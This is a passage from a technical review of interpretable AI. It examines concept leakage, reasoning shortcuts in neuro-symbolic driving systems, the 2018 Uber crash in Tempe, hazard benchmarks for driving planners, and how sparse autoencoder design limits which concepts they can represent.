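
Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but argues that trying to eliminate it is a mistake. Concept labels are expensive, nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, and people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in return for an explanation. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model that allows no leakage can't fully explain the task either.

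The proposed alternative is benign leakage, which has two conditions. First, the scores, or an extra channel beside them, must keep the information that the listed concepts lack. Second, the information about each listed concept must stay in the part of the layer that a person changes when correcting that concept. In the trench example, a benign model would store the trench signal separately from the guardrail score, so correcting the score wouldn't turn off the alarm.

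To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures how well the model decides when all its concept scores are replaced with the true values. On the bird data with only 22 listed concepts, a model with 500 extra unlabelled units and this loss reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a strict model. It predicted the listed concepts almost as well as the strict model, and correcting its concept scores improved its decisions. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models with different random starts.

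This is good evidence that a leaky model can use the listed concepts in much the same way as a strict one. But the extra 26 points of accuracy come from information outside those concepts. The five largest weights don't show how the 500 unlabelled units affect a particular decision, and the model's response to a rare hazard could depend on those units alone.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, found a gap in the proposal. It proved that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount even when the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly does, because the decision network may have adapted to the model's mistakes. For example, if the guardrail score is usually wrong at night and an extra unit detects darkness, the network can learn to reverse the score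 in dark scenes. If an inspector then corrects the score, the network still reverses it and makes the wrong decision.

The added loss covers only the case where people correct every concept, but they usually correct a few. The team tested partial corrections on the bird data with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting each model's concepts in 512 random orders. With the added loss, correcting all 50 lowered the average loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than with no corrections. A second loss term, which penalises any single correction that makes the decision worse, reduced this to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

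The percentages make the harm seem larger than it was. At the worst stage, the loss had risen by an average of 0.0054, and the second term cut this rise to 0.0004. These are averages over many birds, so they could hide a larger effect on a small group. The harm was also greater when the list left more of the task unexplained, which is when people would most need to step in.

### Pain in sheep

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) tests a concept layer on a task where the rare concepts are the important ones. Of its 484 photographs of sheep's faces, 334 show no pain, 126 show moderate pain and 24 show severe pain. The model scores eight states of the ears, eyes and nose from a clinical pain scale, then classifies each photograph using only those eight scores.

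Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán measured each model's agreement with the pain labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. Kappa was 0.609 for an unconstrained network and 0.524 for the concept model. Both models used the same image encoder and the same five-way split of the data. The results varied so much between the five parts that they don't claim the difference is significant.

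The concept model named the state of an ear, eye or nose correctly in 80.1% of cases. Always naming the commonest state for each part would have been right in 86.9%. Recall for each state gives a different picture:

| State | Examples | Share of that body part | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat (no pain) | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% |
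| Eye open (no pain) | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Eye partly closed | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose in a shallow U (no pain) | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% |
| Nose in a shallow V | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Nose in an extended V | 1 | 0.3% | 0% |

The concept model learned to recognise the ear and eye positions that indicate pain. It correctly identified about 53 of the 114 rotated or flipped ears and 61 of the 104 partly closed eyes, and misclassified only about 19 flat ears and 16 open eyes. A model that always predicted the most common state would have identified none of the ears and eyes that indicate pain.

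Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán explain the low overall accuracy as a tradeoff for detecting rare states, but most of the shortfall comes from the nose. The model misread about 224 of the 296 relaxed noses. For ears and eyes alone, the table implies an accuracy of about 91%, against 86% for the constant guess. The 37.1% recall for the shallow V is also poor evidence of detection, because a model that so often mislabels relaxed noses will label some V-shaped ones correctly by chance.

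The nose scores also leak. In twelve photographs that the team examined closely, the model gave six of the eleven noses the most severe state, the extended V. All six were relaxed noses on sheep that the model classified as free of pain, and each score pushed the decision towards "no pain". The model had apparently used the extended V score to represent some visual cue that goes with healthy sheep, so its explanations would list a sign of severe pain as evidence of no pain.

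Two further experiments tested how much the model's pain detection depends on the eight numbers matching their concepts. When the team kept the eight-number layer but removed the concept labels from training, concept accuracy fell to 10.9% while kappa was almost unchanged at 0.528, so the model could detect pain about as well without the numbers representing those concepts. The normal model also lets each part of the face influence the scores of the others. Without this sharing, concept accuracy rose to 91.1% and kappa fell to 0.446, so some of the model's ability to detect pain came from scores that mixed information about several parts.

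Recall for each concept is a better check than pooled accuracy, but it needs enough examples. With 34 flipped ears, the standard error on a recall of 32.4% is about 8 points, and a single extended V allows no estimate. Recall also needs to be paired with a count of false alarms, as the nose shows, and it can't cover a sign that the scale leaves out.

The study doesn't establish whether the concept layer caused a blind spot. The team reports recall of the rare signs only for the concept model and doesn't compare how many of the 24 sheep in severe pain each model found across the full dataset. The unconstrained network might have missed the same animals.

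### Side channels

In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed a separate channel for information that the listed concepts omit. According to Panousis and Marcos, the concept scores then no longer have to carry that information, but the model becomes a partial black box. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel may also carry information about a listed concept, in which case changing the concept's score no longer changes everything the model infers about it.

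In the worst case, the model uses only the side channel. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán first built a model that compared each part of a sheep's face with written descriptions of the clinical signs, with a side channel that ran directly from the image to the decision. Its attention maps looked orderly, and it produced fluent explanations. But removing a description changed the score of the predicted class by only about 0.0001, and such scores typically range from about 1 to 10. The model was not using the descriptions, so its explanations did not reflect how it made its decisions.

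A side channel can be better than hidden leakage if the model also outputs the channel's contribution to the decision. In the trench example, the monitor would raise an alarm, mark every listed fault absent, and attribute the whole alarm to the unnamed side channel. The inspector wouldn't know what was wrong but would have a reason to look at the photograph, and no reason to adjust the guardrail score. The side channel's contribution is easy to calculate when the decision is a weighted sum, because the contributions add up.

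### Finding the missing concepts automatically

Designers could instead extend the list of concepts. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder's large dictionary of unnamed features and an unconstrained model, the teacher. Each round, the method finds the inputs where the concept model differs most from the teacher. It identifies parts of those inputs that affect the teacher's decision but not the concept model's, then adds the dictionary feature that best accounts for the difference. After the last round, a person or an automated system names the selected features.

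On six image datasets, the resulting models matched or beat the teacher's accuracy or came within about two points of it. On five of the six, they used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a simple classifier that takes the whole dictionary as input. On the harder skin lesion dataset, the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy, compared with 27 or fewer on three of the easier datasets.

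The search is well suited to finding unlisted hazards in one respect, because it concentrates on the inputs with the largest errors. But several steps favour common concepts. The method discards candidates that appear in too few of the inputs it examines, and it scores each remaining one by

‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j holds the strength of feature j on every input and R holds the remaining differences from the teacher. If a feature is equally strong on n inputs and the difference on each of them is r, the score is r√n. A trench feature that would correct a difference of 1 in 20 scenes scores 4.5. A feature that would correct a difference of 0.25 in 500 scenes scores 5.6, so it goes first. The trench feature could follow in a later round, unless the search has already stopped because accuracy is close enough to the teacher's.

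The teacher also limits what the concept model can learn. Stammer and colleagues note that the concept model copies the teacher's shortcuts and can't use a concept missing from the dictionary. If the teacher doesn't detect bulging trenches, the search won't reveal them.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* does without a fixed list.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a design in which a text classifier classifies an image from a written caption, which can in principle mention anything. For the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each dataset, the researchers added one concept typical of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. Because the added concept came from the correct answer, this shows that the classifier responds to the text, but not that the caption would have mentioned an unexpected danger.

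### Language models with concept layers

Stammer and colleagues also applied their method to text, using the internal activations of a language model. With about 94 concepts, a classifier of news topics reached 90.4% accuracy, 0.2 percentage points below its teacher. With 100 concepts, a classifier that identifies the role of sentences in medical abstracts reached 76.0%, the same as its teacher. With a weak teacher, the concept model's accuracy on the medical abstracts fell to 43.8%, while a simple classifier using the whole dictionary reached 70.9%.

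The names of these concepts only roughly indicate what activates them. One language model described each concept from the texts that activated it most, and a second used the description to predict how strongly the concept would respond to new texts. The predictions correlated with the actual responses at 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical abstracts, so the descriptions accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. A concept could therefore respond to much that its name doesn't suggest.

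These models classify text. Steerling-8B generates it, but its developers measured the concept layer's effect on average loss. They could test for a blind spot by removing a rare hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, from the list of concepts, retraining, and comparing the result with a model that has no concept layer. If only the model without the layer warned about the interaction, the layer would have caused the omission. If both did, the reported share of Steerling-8B's prediction that its concepts don't explain should rise on those answers.

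## Driving systems that decide from named objects

A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from labels and then learns how to decide from them. In some driving systems, engineers write the decision step themselves as traffic rules. Because the rules are fixed, the network can learn its concepts from examples of correct driving, without anyone labelling the objects in each image. This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't ensure that each concept detects the object it is named after. For example, because the rules require stopping for both pedestrians and red lights, the network can classify every pedestrian as a red light and the car will still stop every time it should.

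### Twenty-one concepts and four actions

BDD-OIA is a dataset of about 22,500 dashcam images that researchers use to study such systems. Each image has labels for the acceptable actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 yes-or-no concepts that might explain them, such as a green light, a traffic sign, a rider or a solid line on the left. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give examples of the rules that link the two:

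- a light can't be red and green at once
- the road is clear if no car, person, rider or other obstacle is on it
- a green light, moving traffic ahead or a clear road permits the car to move forward

Unlike the building-site checklist, this list has a catch-all entry, "other obstacle", so it can in principle cover a fallen ladder. But the second rule makes omissions more dangerous, because if the network misses an obstacle, the system treats the road as clear, which is a reason to drive on.

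Systems of this kind are called neuro-symbolic, because a neural network recognises the concepts and a logical program applies the rules. In DeepProbLog, one of the best-known designs, the probability of an action y for an image x is

p(y | x) = sum of p(c | x) over all concept lists c from which the rules derive y

Training raises the probability of the correct action, summed over concept lists. It doesn't favor the true list over any other that leads to the same action.

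### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a network misidentifies concepts but still produces the right answers. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, α(g) the concepts the network outputs, and β the rules that turn concepts into an action. The network has learned a shortcut if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every training scene, but α(g) differs from g in some of them.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, illustrate this with three concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and here it may go otherwise. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees either one behaves as follows:

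| Scene | True concepts | Reported concepts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, no light | none | none | go |
| Green light | green | green | go |
| Red light | red | red | stop |
| Pedestrian, no light | pedestrian | red | stop |
| Pedestrian at a green light | green, pedestrian | red | stop |
| Pedestrian at a red light | red, pedestrian | red | stop |

The network never reports a pedestrian, yet the car does the right thing in all six scenes. Four of the six combinations lead to a stop and two to going ahead, and the network can swap any combination for another with the same action without changing what the car does. This allows 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024 readings that produce the right action in every scene, only one of which is correct.

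Adding more scenes of the same kinds doesn't rule out shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) classes the rules of BDD-OIA as ambiguous, meaning that shortcuts remain even if the training data contain every possible combination of concepts.

Giving each concept its own network helps only if the network's input leaves out the objects for other concepts. When a model adds two handwritten digits, researchers can cut the picture in half and process each digit alone, which removes the shortcuts if the training data also cover every possible sum. A street scene is harder to split this way, so a network assigned to red lights still gets an image that includes pedestrians and may respond to them.

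### The ambulance variant

The confusion becomes deadly when the rules change. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) considers a vehicle that may run a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road. Engineers can make such a change without retraining the network, which is one attraction of written rules. But in the last three scenes of the table, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the new rule lets the vehicle go and it drives into the person.

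The usual safeguards would not reveal the problem beforehand. The car has taken the correct action every time, so nobody has a reason to question its explanation for stopping, "red light", which is false in two of the six scenes. Engineers can also use formal verification to prove that a system always stops for pedestrians, but the proof applies only when the network reports the concept "pedestrian". This network never reports it, so the proof would succeed without making anyone safer.

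This looks like a blind spot, but a matched baseline is hard to define. An ordinary network that maps images directly to actions has no rule to replace, so it would need new training on emergency scenes, which would also help the neuro-symbolic system. If some of those scenes require the ambulance to pass a red light but stop for a pedestrian, a network that merges the red-light and pedestrian concepts gets some actions wrong, so training discourages the shortcut. But if emergencies are very rare in the data, correcting the shortcut barely changes the average loss.

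Researchers could compare the two kinds of system fairly using SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart to BDD-OIA built by Bortolotti and colleagues. Its program generates three-dimensional traffic scenes, so researchers can control how often each combination appears. They could train both systems on the same mixture of ordinary and emergency scenes, then measure how many emergency scenes each needs before it reliably stops for a pedestrian at a red light. A blind spot would appear as a range of emergency-scene counts at which only the ordinary network reliably stops.

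### Labels that leave out pedestrians

The most reliable remedy is to label the concepts, so that the network learns directly what a pedestrian is. Bortolotti and colleagues call this the only general way to rule out shortcuts. It works only if the labels match what is in the picture, and those in BDD-OIA often don't.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two images in which pedestrians cross in front of the car. In the first, the pedestrians are the only reason to stop, and the annotators marked them. In the second, the light is also red, and the annotators marked the light but not the pedestrians. The labels record why the car stopped, so they omit people who made no difference to that decision.

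A network that learned these labels perfectly would report a red light and no pedestrian in the second image. The same error kills someone in the ambulance variant, but here the remedy causes it. Tests wouldn't reveal the error either, because a network that did report the pedestrians would score lower for not matching the annotators' labels. The pedestrians missing from the labels are peripheral in the strict sense, since the ordinary driving task doesn't require the system to notice them.

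Andolfi and Giunchiglia don't count how often this happens. Their table of label frequencies doesn't help, because it lists a rider as an obstacle in 23% of training images and a car in only 1%, which suggests that some rows are misnamed. They also found the opposite error, an image labelled with a rider who had already moved far away. The annotators had apparently judged the scene from earlier frames, but the network is given only one.

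### Making the system doubt its concepts

Marconato and colleagues measured the problem by testing DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA. DeepProbLog's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72% for actions but only 34% for concepts. It also assigned high confidence to wrong concept predictions, with a calibration error (the average gap between its confidence in a concept and its accuracy) of 84%.

Their method, BEARS, trains several networks in turn, usually five to ten, and rewards each for choosing correct actions while disagreeing with the earlier ones about the concepts. The networks have to agree on a concept when the rules and data determine what it means. Otherwise they learn different shortcuts, and the average of their outputs is uncertain. BEARS doesn't try to correct the concepts, but on BDD-OIA it lowered the calibration error for all concepts taken together from 84% to 58%, compared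 with 68% for the strongest competing method. The error fell from 75% to 14% for the concepts behind moving forward and stopping, and from 59% to 2% for those behind left turns.

Doubt helps an engineer see which concepts not to trust, but it wouldn't make the ambulance both safe and useful. Suppose one network labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another labels both as "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives a 50% chance of a pedestrian when someone is crossing, and also when the light is red and nobody is crossing. An ambulance that stops at that level of risk avoids the pedestrian but also waits at every red light, so the emergency rule has no effect.

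This uncertainty can, however, help decide which objects to label. In a task with coloured shapes, the team requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, the system recognised more than 90% of concepts correctly after 50 requests, compared with about 75% when the team chose objects at random or by a single network's confidence.

### Anchoring concepts to a few examples

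Andolfi and Giunchiglia do try to correct the concepts, using very few labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and averages the lists of a few labelled examples to get a prototype for each concept. The probability of concept c depends on how close a new image is to its prototype, m_c:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / sum of exp(−‖z − m_k‖²) over the competing concepts k

When the rules push the network to change its answer, the size of the change now also depends on which labelled examples the image resembles. This makes it harder for the rules to get the network to label a pedestrian as a red light when the pedestrian looks like the labelled pedestrians.

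The method works well on handwritten digits. In a task where the system is given only selected pairs of digits and their sums, standard DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 4% for the digits. Adding prototypes and one labelled example of each digit raised the score to 96%.

The results on driving are much weaker. With 126 labelled images, the F1 score for concepts rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the standard deviations are 0.13 and 0.15, so the improvement is uncertain. The same method scored 0.34 in the BEARS experiments, which suggests the two set-ups aren't comparable. Concept collapse, a measure of how far a system merges different concepts into one, fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, but accuracy in choosing actions also fell, from 77% to 63%.

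That drop may mean that the system had relied on its misreadings to choose actions, much as some concept bottleneck models lost most of their accuracy when researchers stopped the leakage. It may also just mean that 126 images are too few to learn from. Either way, a manufacturer comparing the two systems by their actions would keep the one that identifies concepts less accurately.

Plain accuracy would be an even worse measure of how well a model recognises the concepts because, as with the bird attributes, most concepts are absent from most images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia first trained another version on the labelled images without prototypes. It got 82% of the yes-or-no answers right, but its F1 score was 0.05.

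### Fixed rules against end-to-end training

Results on simpler tasks suggest that named concepts can help. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) compares ways of teaching vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to apply a known rule. In one task, the image shows a row of handwritten zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Some models were trained end to end, directly from image to answer, on rows of three digits. In the other approach, the model only names the digits, and a separate logical program applies the rule.

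| Method | 3 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training | 99.8% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Named digits and exact rule | 97.4% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, after training to name digits | 99.8% | 90.5% | 83.8% |

On longer rows, the end-to-end model was right about half the time, no better than guessing, so nothing it had learned carried over. Naming the digits kept the reasoning correct, and the remaining errors came from misread digits.

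End-to-end training doesn't always have the advantage. On a task about coloured shapes, its accuracy fell from 99.97% with three shapes to 57.8% with seven. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different base model, accuracy stayed at 97.7%, almost the same as with named shapes and an exact rule.

These tasks also avoid the two problems that matter most in driving. The list of concepts is complete, because only the digits affect the answer. The base model had also learned what digits are before it encountered the rule, so it did not need to redefine them. This suggests a practical remedy for driving systems, which is to take the concept of a pedestrian from a model that learned it elsewhere and keep it fixed while training on the driving task.

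Even the system with the exact rule could answer correctly while getting concepts wrong. With seven shapes and no extra training, it answered 92.2% of questions correctly, but its concept accuracy was only 62.4%. Many errors about a shape's colour don't change the answer, just as mistaking a pedestrian for a red light doesn't change the decision to stop.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The report shows how a system can detect a person and still fail to keep track of her because of how it names objects.

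The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system assigned every object to a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or "other", and used the class to predict where the object would go. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes, and treated "other" objects as stationary. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

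Instead, the system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, "other" and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. She was moving steadily towards the car's lane, but none of the system's predictions put her in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before impact. At that point it classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path.

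By then it was too late to stop within the limits Uber had set. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and the system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. At that rate the car needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at its travelling speed. A correct prediction at any time in the preceding four seconds would have left enough room.

Uber's engineers chose object classes because they are convenient for predicting movement, not to make the system interpretable. The crash is therefore not an example of an interpretability constraint causing harm, but a system that uses a list of object classes to be interpretable could fail in the same way.

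The classes were only one of several causes of the crash. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second after it recognised a danger, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. That delay used up nearly all the time left before the collision. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them.

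The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. It also blamed Uber, whose inadequate safety culture had led it to assess risks poorly, supervise its operators ineffectively and do too little about their tendency to trust the automation. It added that Herzberg was impaired and that Arizona had overseen the testing too loosely.

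There is no matched system without named classes to compare with the one in this crash. Volvo's braking system comes closest, but it also recognises types of object, so its success in simulation supports a better design, not the removal of names. The named classes did help after the crash, because the system had logged each class and predicted path, which let investigators work out, almost to the tenth of a second, why it did not brake. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay.

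### Planners without a list of objects

Object lists may not be the main reason that cars overlook people. Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that planners working directly from camera images often do no better than those that use object lists.

For *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a parked car into real driving scenes, at a point the self-driving car would have reached in half a second to two seconds. They changed nothing else in the images, so any difference between a planner's plans with and without the object comes from the object. They tested six planners, four built on vision-language models and two on models that generate video.

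The main score is how much the share of safe plans changes when the planner can see the object, compared with its plan for the original scene. For four of the planners, seeing a pedestrian raised this share by at most 2.1 percentage points. When the pedestrian was crossing, 35% of the plans from AutoVLA, one of the four, changed by less than 5 centimetres on average. Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, a gain of 35.7 points when a standing pedestrian was two seconds away, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

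The planners had enough visual evidence of the hazards. An ordinary object detector, which sorts what it sees into a fixed set of classes, found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. A planner that decides from named objects would therefore probably have had a person on its list, and a simple rule could have made it brake. Theodoridis and colleagues didn't test such a planner, so this is a guess.

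Two of the planners, the Alpamayo models, write out their reasoning before they choose a path. In most scenes with an added pedestrian, this text mentioned the person and the need to slow down or stop, but the planned path usually included too little braking to avoid a collision. The models still collided in most scenes when the researchers explicitly instructed them to stop at once. This is the reverse of a reasoning shortcut, because correct text accompanied a wrong action. In both cases, a reader who trusted the explanation would misjudge the car.

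The most likely cause is a shortage of examples of emergency braking. Theodoridis and colleagues took a partly trained version of ReCogDrive, another of the planners, and briefly trained it further on edited scenes in which the correct response was to brake hard. Its gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while its score on ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. It also braked for animals, which the extra training didn't include, with a gain of 28.1 points. The extra training changed only the part of the model that chooses the path, so the rest must already have detected that something was in the way.

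Over three stages of ordinary training, ReCogDrive's gain for parked cars at low speeds fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3, while its score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8. An unconstrained model can therefore become less responsive to rare hazards while its average score improves. However, the test examines only a single four-second plan, and a car on the road would keep replanning and might brake later.

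In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of dangers. They used image-editing models to add hazards to 3,181 real scenes, including pedestrians who emerge from behind other objects, blocked lanes and collapsed road surfaces. All seven planners they tested drove into the marked danger zone in most cases, from 78.1% for the best to 92.1% for the worst. One planner, VAD, represents the scene as separate vectors for road users and map features, which is closer to a list of objects than the others' designs. It entered the zone in 80.3% of cases, near the middle of the group. The planners differ in too many other ways for this result to show much about the effect of using object lists, but it gives no sign that the more structured design was at a particular disadvantage.

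### Records that add to the image

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a structured description of the risk helps. One vision-language model used a list of the benchmark's hazard types to examine each scene, then filled in a record of whether a hazard was present, what type it was, and what the car should do. A second model then chose one of five strategies, such as slowing down, stopping or preparing to go around. The second model's choices were acceptable in 70.7% of cases with the record and 51.9% without it. The share of hazardous scenes in which the second model was not cautious enough fell from 45.5% to 29.2% with the record.

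This is some evidence that naming hazards can prevent misses, but the record's structure may not be the only cause. The record included a recommended strategy from another model, so the second model had extra advice as well as a clearer description. The version without records also had no list of hazard types. A fairer comparison would give that version the same list and advice in ordinary text.

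Unlike the other designs in this section, this one gives the second model the image along with the record. A hazard missing from the record can therefore still influence the decision, which is impossible in a system restricted to named objects. The design could still become harmful if the model learns to rely on the record and gives less weight to the image when the record indicates that no hazard is present.

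The published test can't show whether the list creates a blind spot, because every hazard in the benchmark belongs to a type on the list. Researchers could remove one family of hazards, such as damaged road surfaces, from the list and rerun the test on scenes that contain them. If the second model missed more of these hazards than it did with no record, the list would have created a blind spot, even though the model received the whole image.

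## Which concepts a sparse autoencoder can represent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) affects only which of the model's concepts people can see, which depends partly on how its designers enforce sparsity. Unlike a driving system's list of objects, it has no effect on the model's decisions.

### From activations to dictionary entries

Let x be the list of activations at one layer of a language model as it processes one token, which is a word or part of a word. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that much of this research uses, x contains 2,304 numbers. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, give the standard design:

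h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder, in the first line, computes a score for each dictionary entry, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The resulting numbers, h, are the latents. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each latent by its entry's direction (a column of W_D) and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents, a penalty that favours using few of them. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active latents per token.

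Several variants change how the encoder enforces sparsity. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its score exceeds a learned threshold. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token.

### Flat boundaries and fixed budgets

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that these choices also determine which concepts a latent can match. They start by describing the encoder's last step as a projection, which replaces the list of scores v with the nearest list in a permitted set S:

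Π_S(v) = the π in S with the smallest ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S is the set of all lists without negative numbers. TopK also limits each list to k non-zero entries. If the scores are 3, 1 and −2, ReLU gives 3, 1 and 0, while TopK with k = 1 gives 3, 0 and 0. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection that switches each latent on or off.

A ReLU latent is active if w·x + b is above zero, which is true of all activations on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

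A TopK latent is active if its score is among the k highest. If we ignore the constants b, doubling x doubles every score without changing their order, so only the direction of x determines which latents are active. TopK therefore works best when concepts differ in direction. It also uses the same number of latents for every token, which suits concepts that all have the same dimension (the number of independent ways in which a concept's examples vary).

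Some concepts in language models don't fit a sparse autoencoder's assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier findings that truth can correspond to a single direction, while the days of the week form a circle in two dimensions and refusing a request involves several directions. They compare their result with Locatello and colleagues' proof that disentanglement requires the right inductive bias.

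The flat boundary is a problem even in one dimension. Suppose three equally common concepts have the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU latent can be active for 2 and 3, or for 1 and 2, but not for 2 alone. The best single latent for the middle concept therefore has 100% recall and 50% precision. A reader could still identify the middle concept with two latents, by checking that one with a threshold of 1.5 is active and one with a threshold of 2.5 is not.

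This failure doesn't meet the usual test for a blind spot, because the matched baseline for SAEs would also fail on the middle concept. That baseline is a dense probe, which is usually linear and so has a flat boundary too. Only a probe with a curved boundary could show that the activations contain the concept.

### Tests with concepts of the wrong shape

Hindupur and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with two coordinates, where each concept was a cluster of points. Clusters far from the origin were easy to separate with a straight line, unlike those near it. For an easy cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1. For a difficult one, no setting raised the score above 0.5. TopK's scores were about the same for both clusters, and not very high.

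A second experiment represented five concepts as clusters of points in 128 dimensions. The points in each cluster varied in a different number of independent directions: 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126. TopK reconstructed a cluster well, with an error below 20% of its variance, only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a k that suited the simplest concept was far too small for the most complex. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters and kept the error below 20% on nearly all of them.

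The team then designed an SAE for both kinds of concept. SpaDE gives each latent a prototype w_i, a point in the space of activations, and measures the squared distance to it:

h = Sparsemax(−c × d), where d_i = ‖x − w_i‖²

Here c is a scaling factor, and Sparsemax finds the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is nearest to its input. With two prototypes and c = 1, squared distances of 0.2 and 0.5 give latents of 0.65 and 0.35. If the second squared distance is 1.5 instead, the latents are 1 and 0. A latent is therefore active only in a region around its prototype, and the number of active latents can vary.

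SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the easy and the difficult cluster. They also scored 1 for parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. SpaDE had the best-matching latents for all ten classes of photographs in an image model's activations, and its latents for four classes, including French horns and gas pumps, matched perfectly.

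These results show that the choice of encoder can hide a concept from someone who reads latents one at a time. They are weaker evidence about rare hazards, because the image classes were all common, with about 1,500 photographs each. Hindupur and colleagues also studied only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a dangerous request may also be polite, urgent and in French. SpaDE also requires concepts to lie at a distance from one another. Because its latents always add up to 1, at least one is active for every input, so even an unfamiliar activation gets the label of the nearest prototype. Only a large reconstruction error would suggest that the label is wrong.

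### Concepts that vary continuously

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts such as temperature, colour and year in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The activations for each concept lie along a curve or a curved surface, which the paper calls a manifold. This shape affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the typical position for one value to that for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's outputs also changed gradually.

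An SAE could represent such a curve with a small group of latents that are active along all of it, or give each stretch of the curve its own latent. The five designs the team tested did something in between, with many overlapping latents that each covered part of the curve. When the concept was the year, most of the SAEs had some latents that were active for years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. All the SAEs in the analysis reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the activations, so they kept most of the information, but none had a single latent for the concept.

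This could mislead someone who monitors a scale of severity. If a model represents drug doses along a curve, a latent labelled "high dose" might be active for only part of the dangerous range. A test that used only doses from that part would not reveal the gap.

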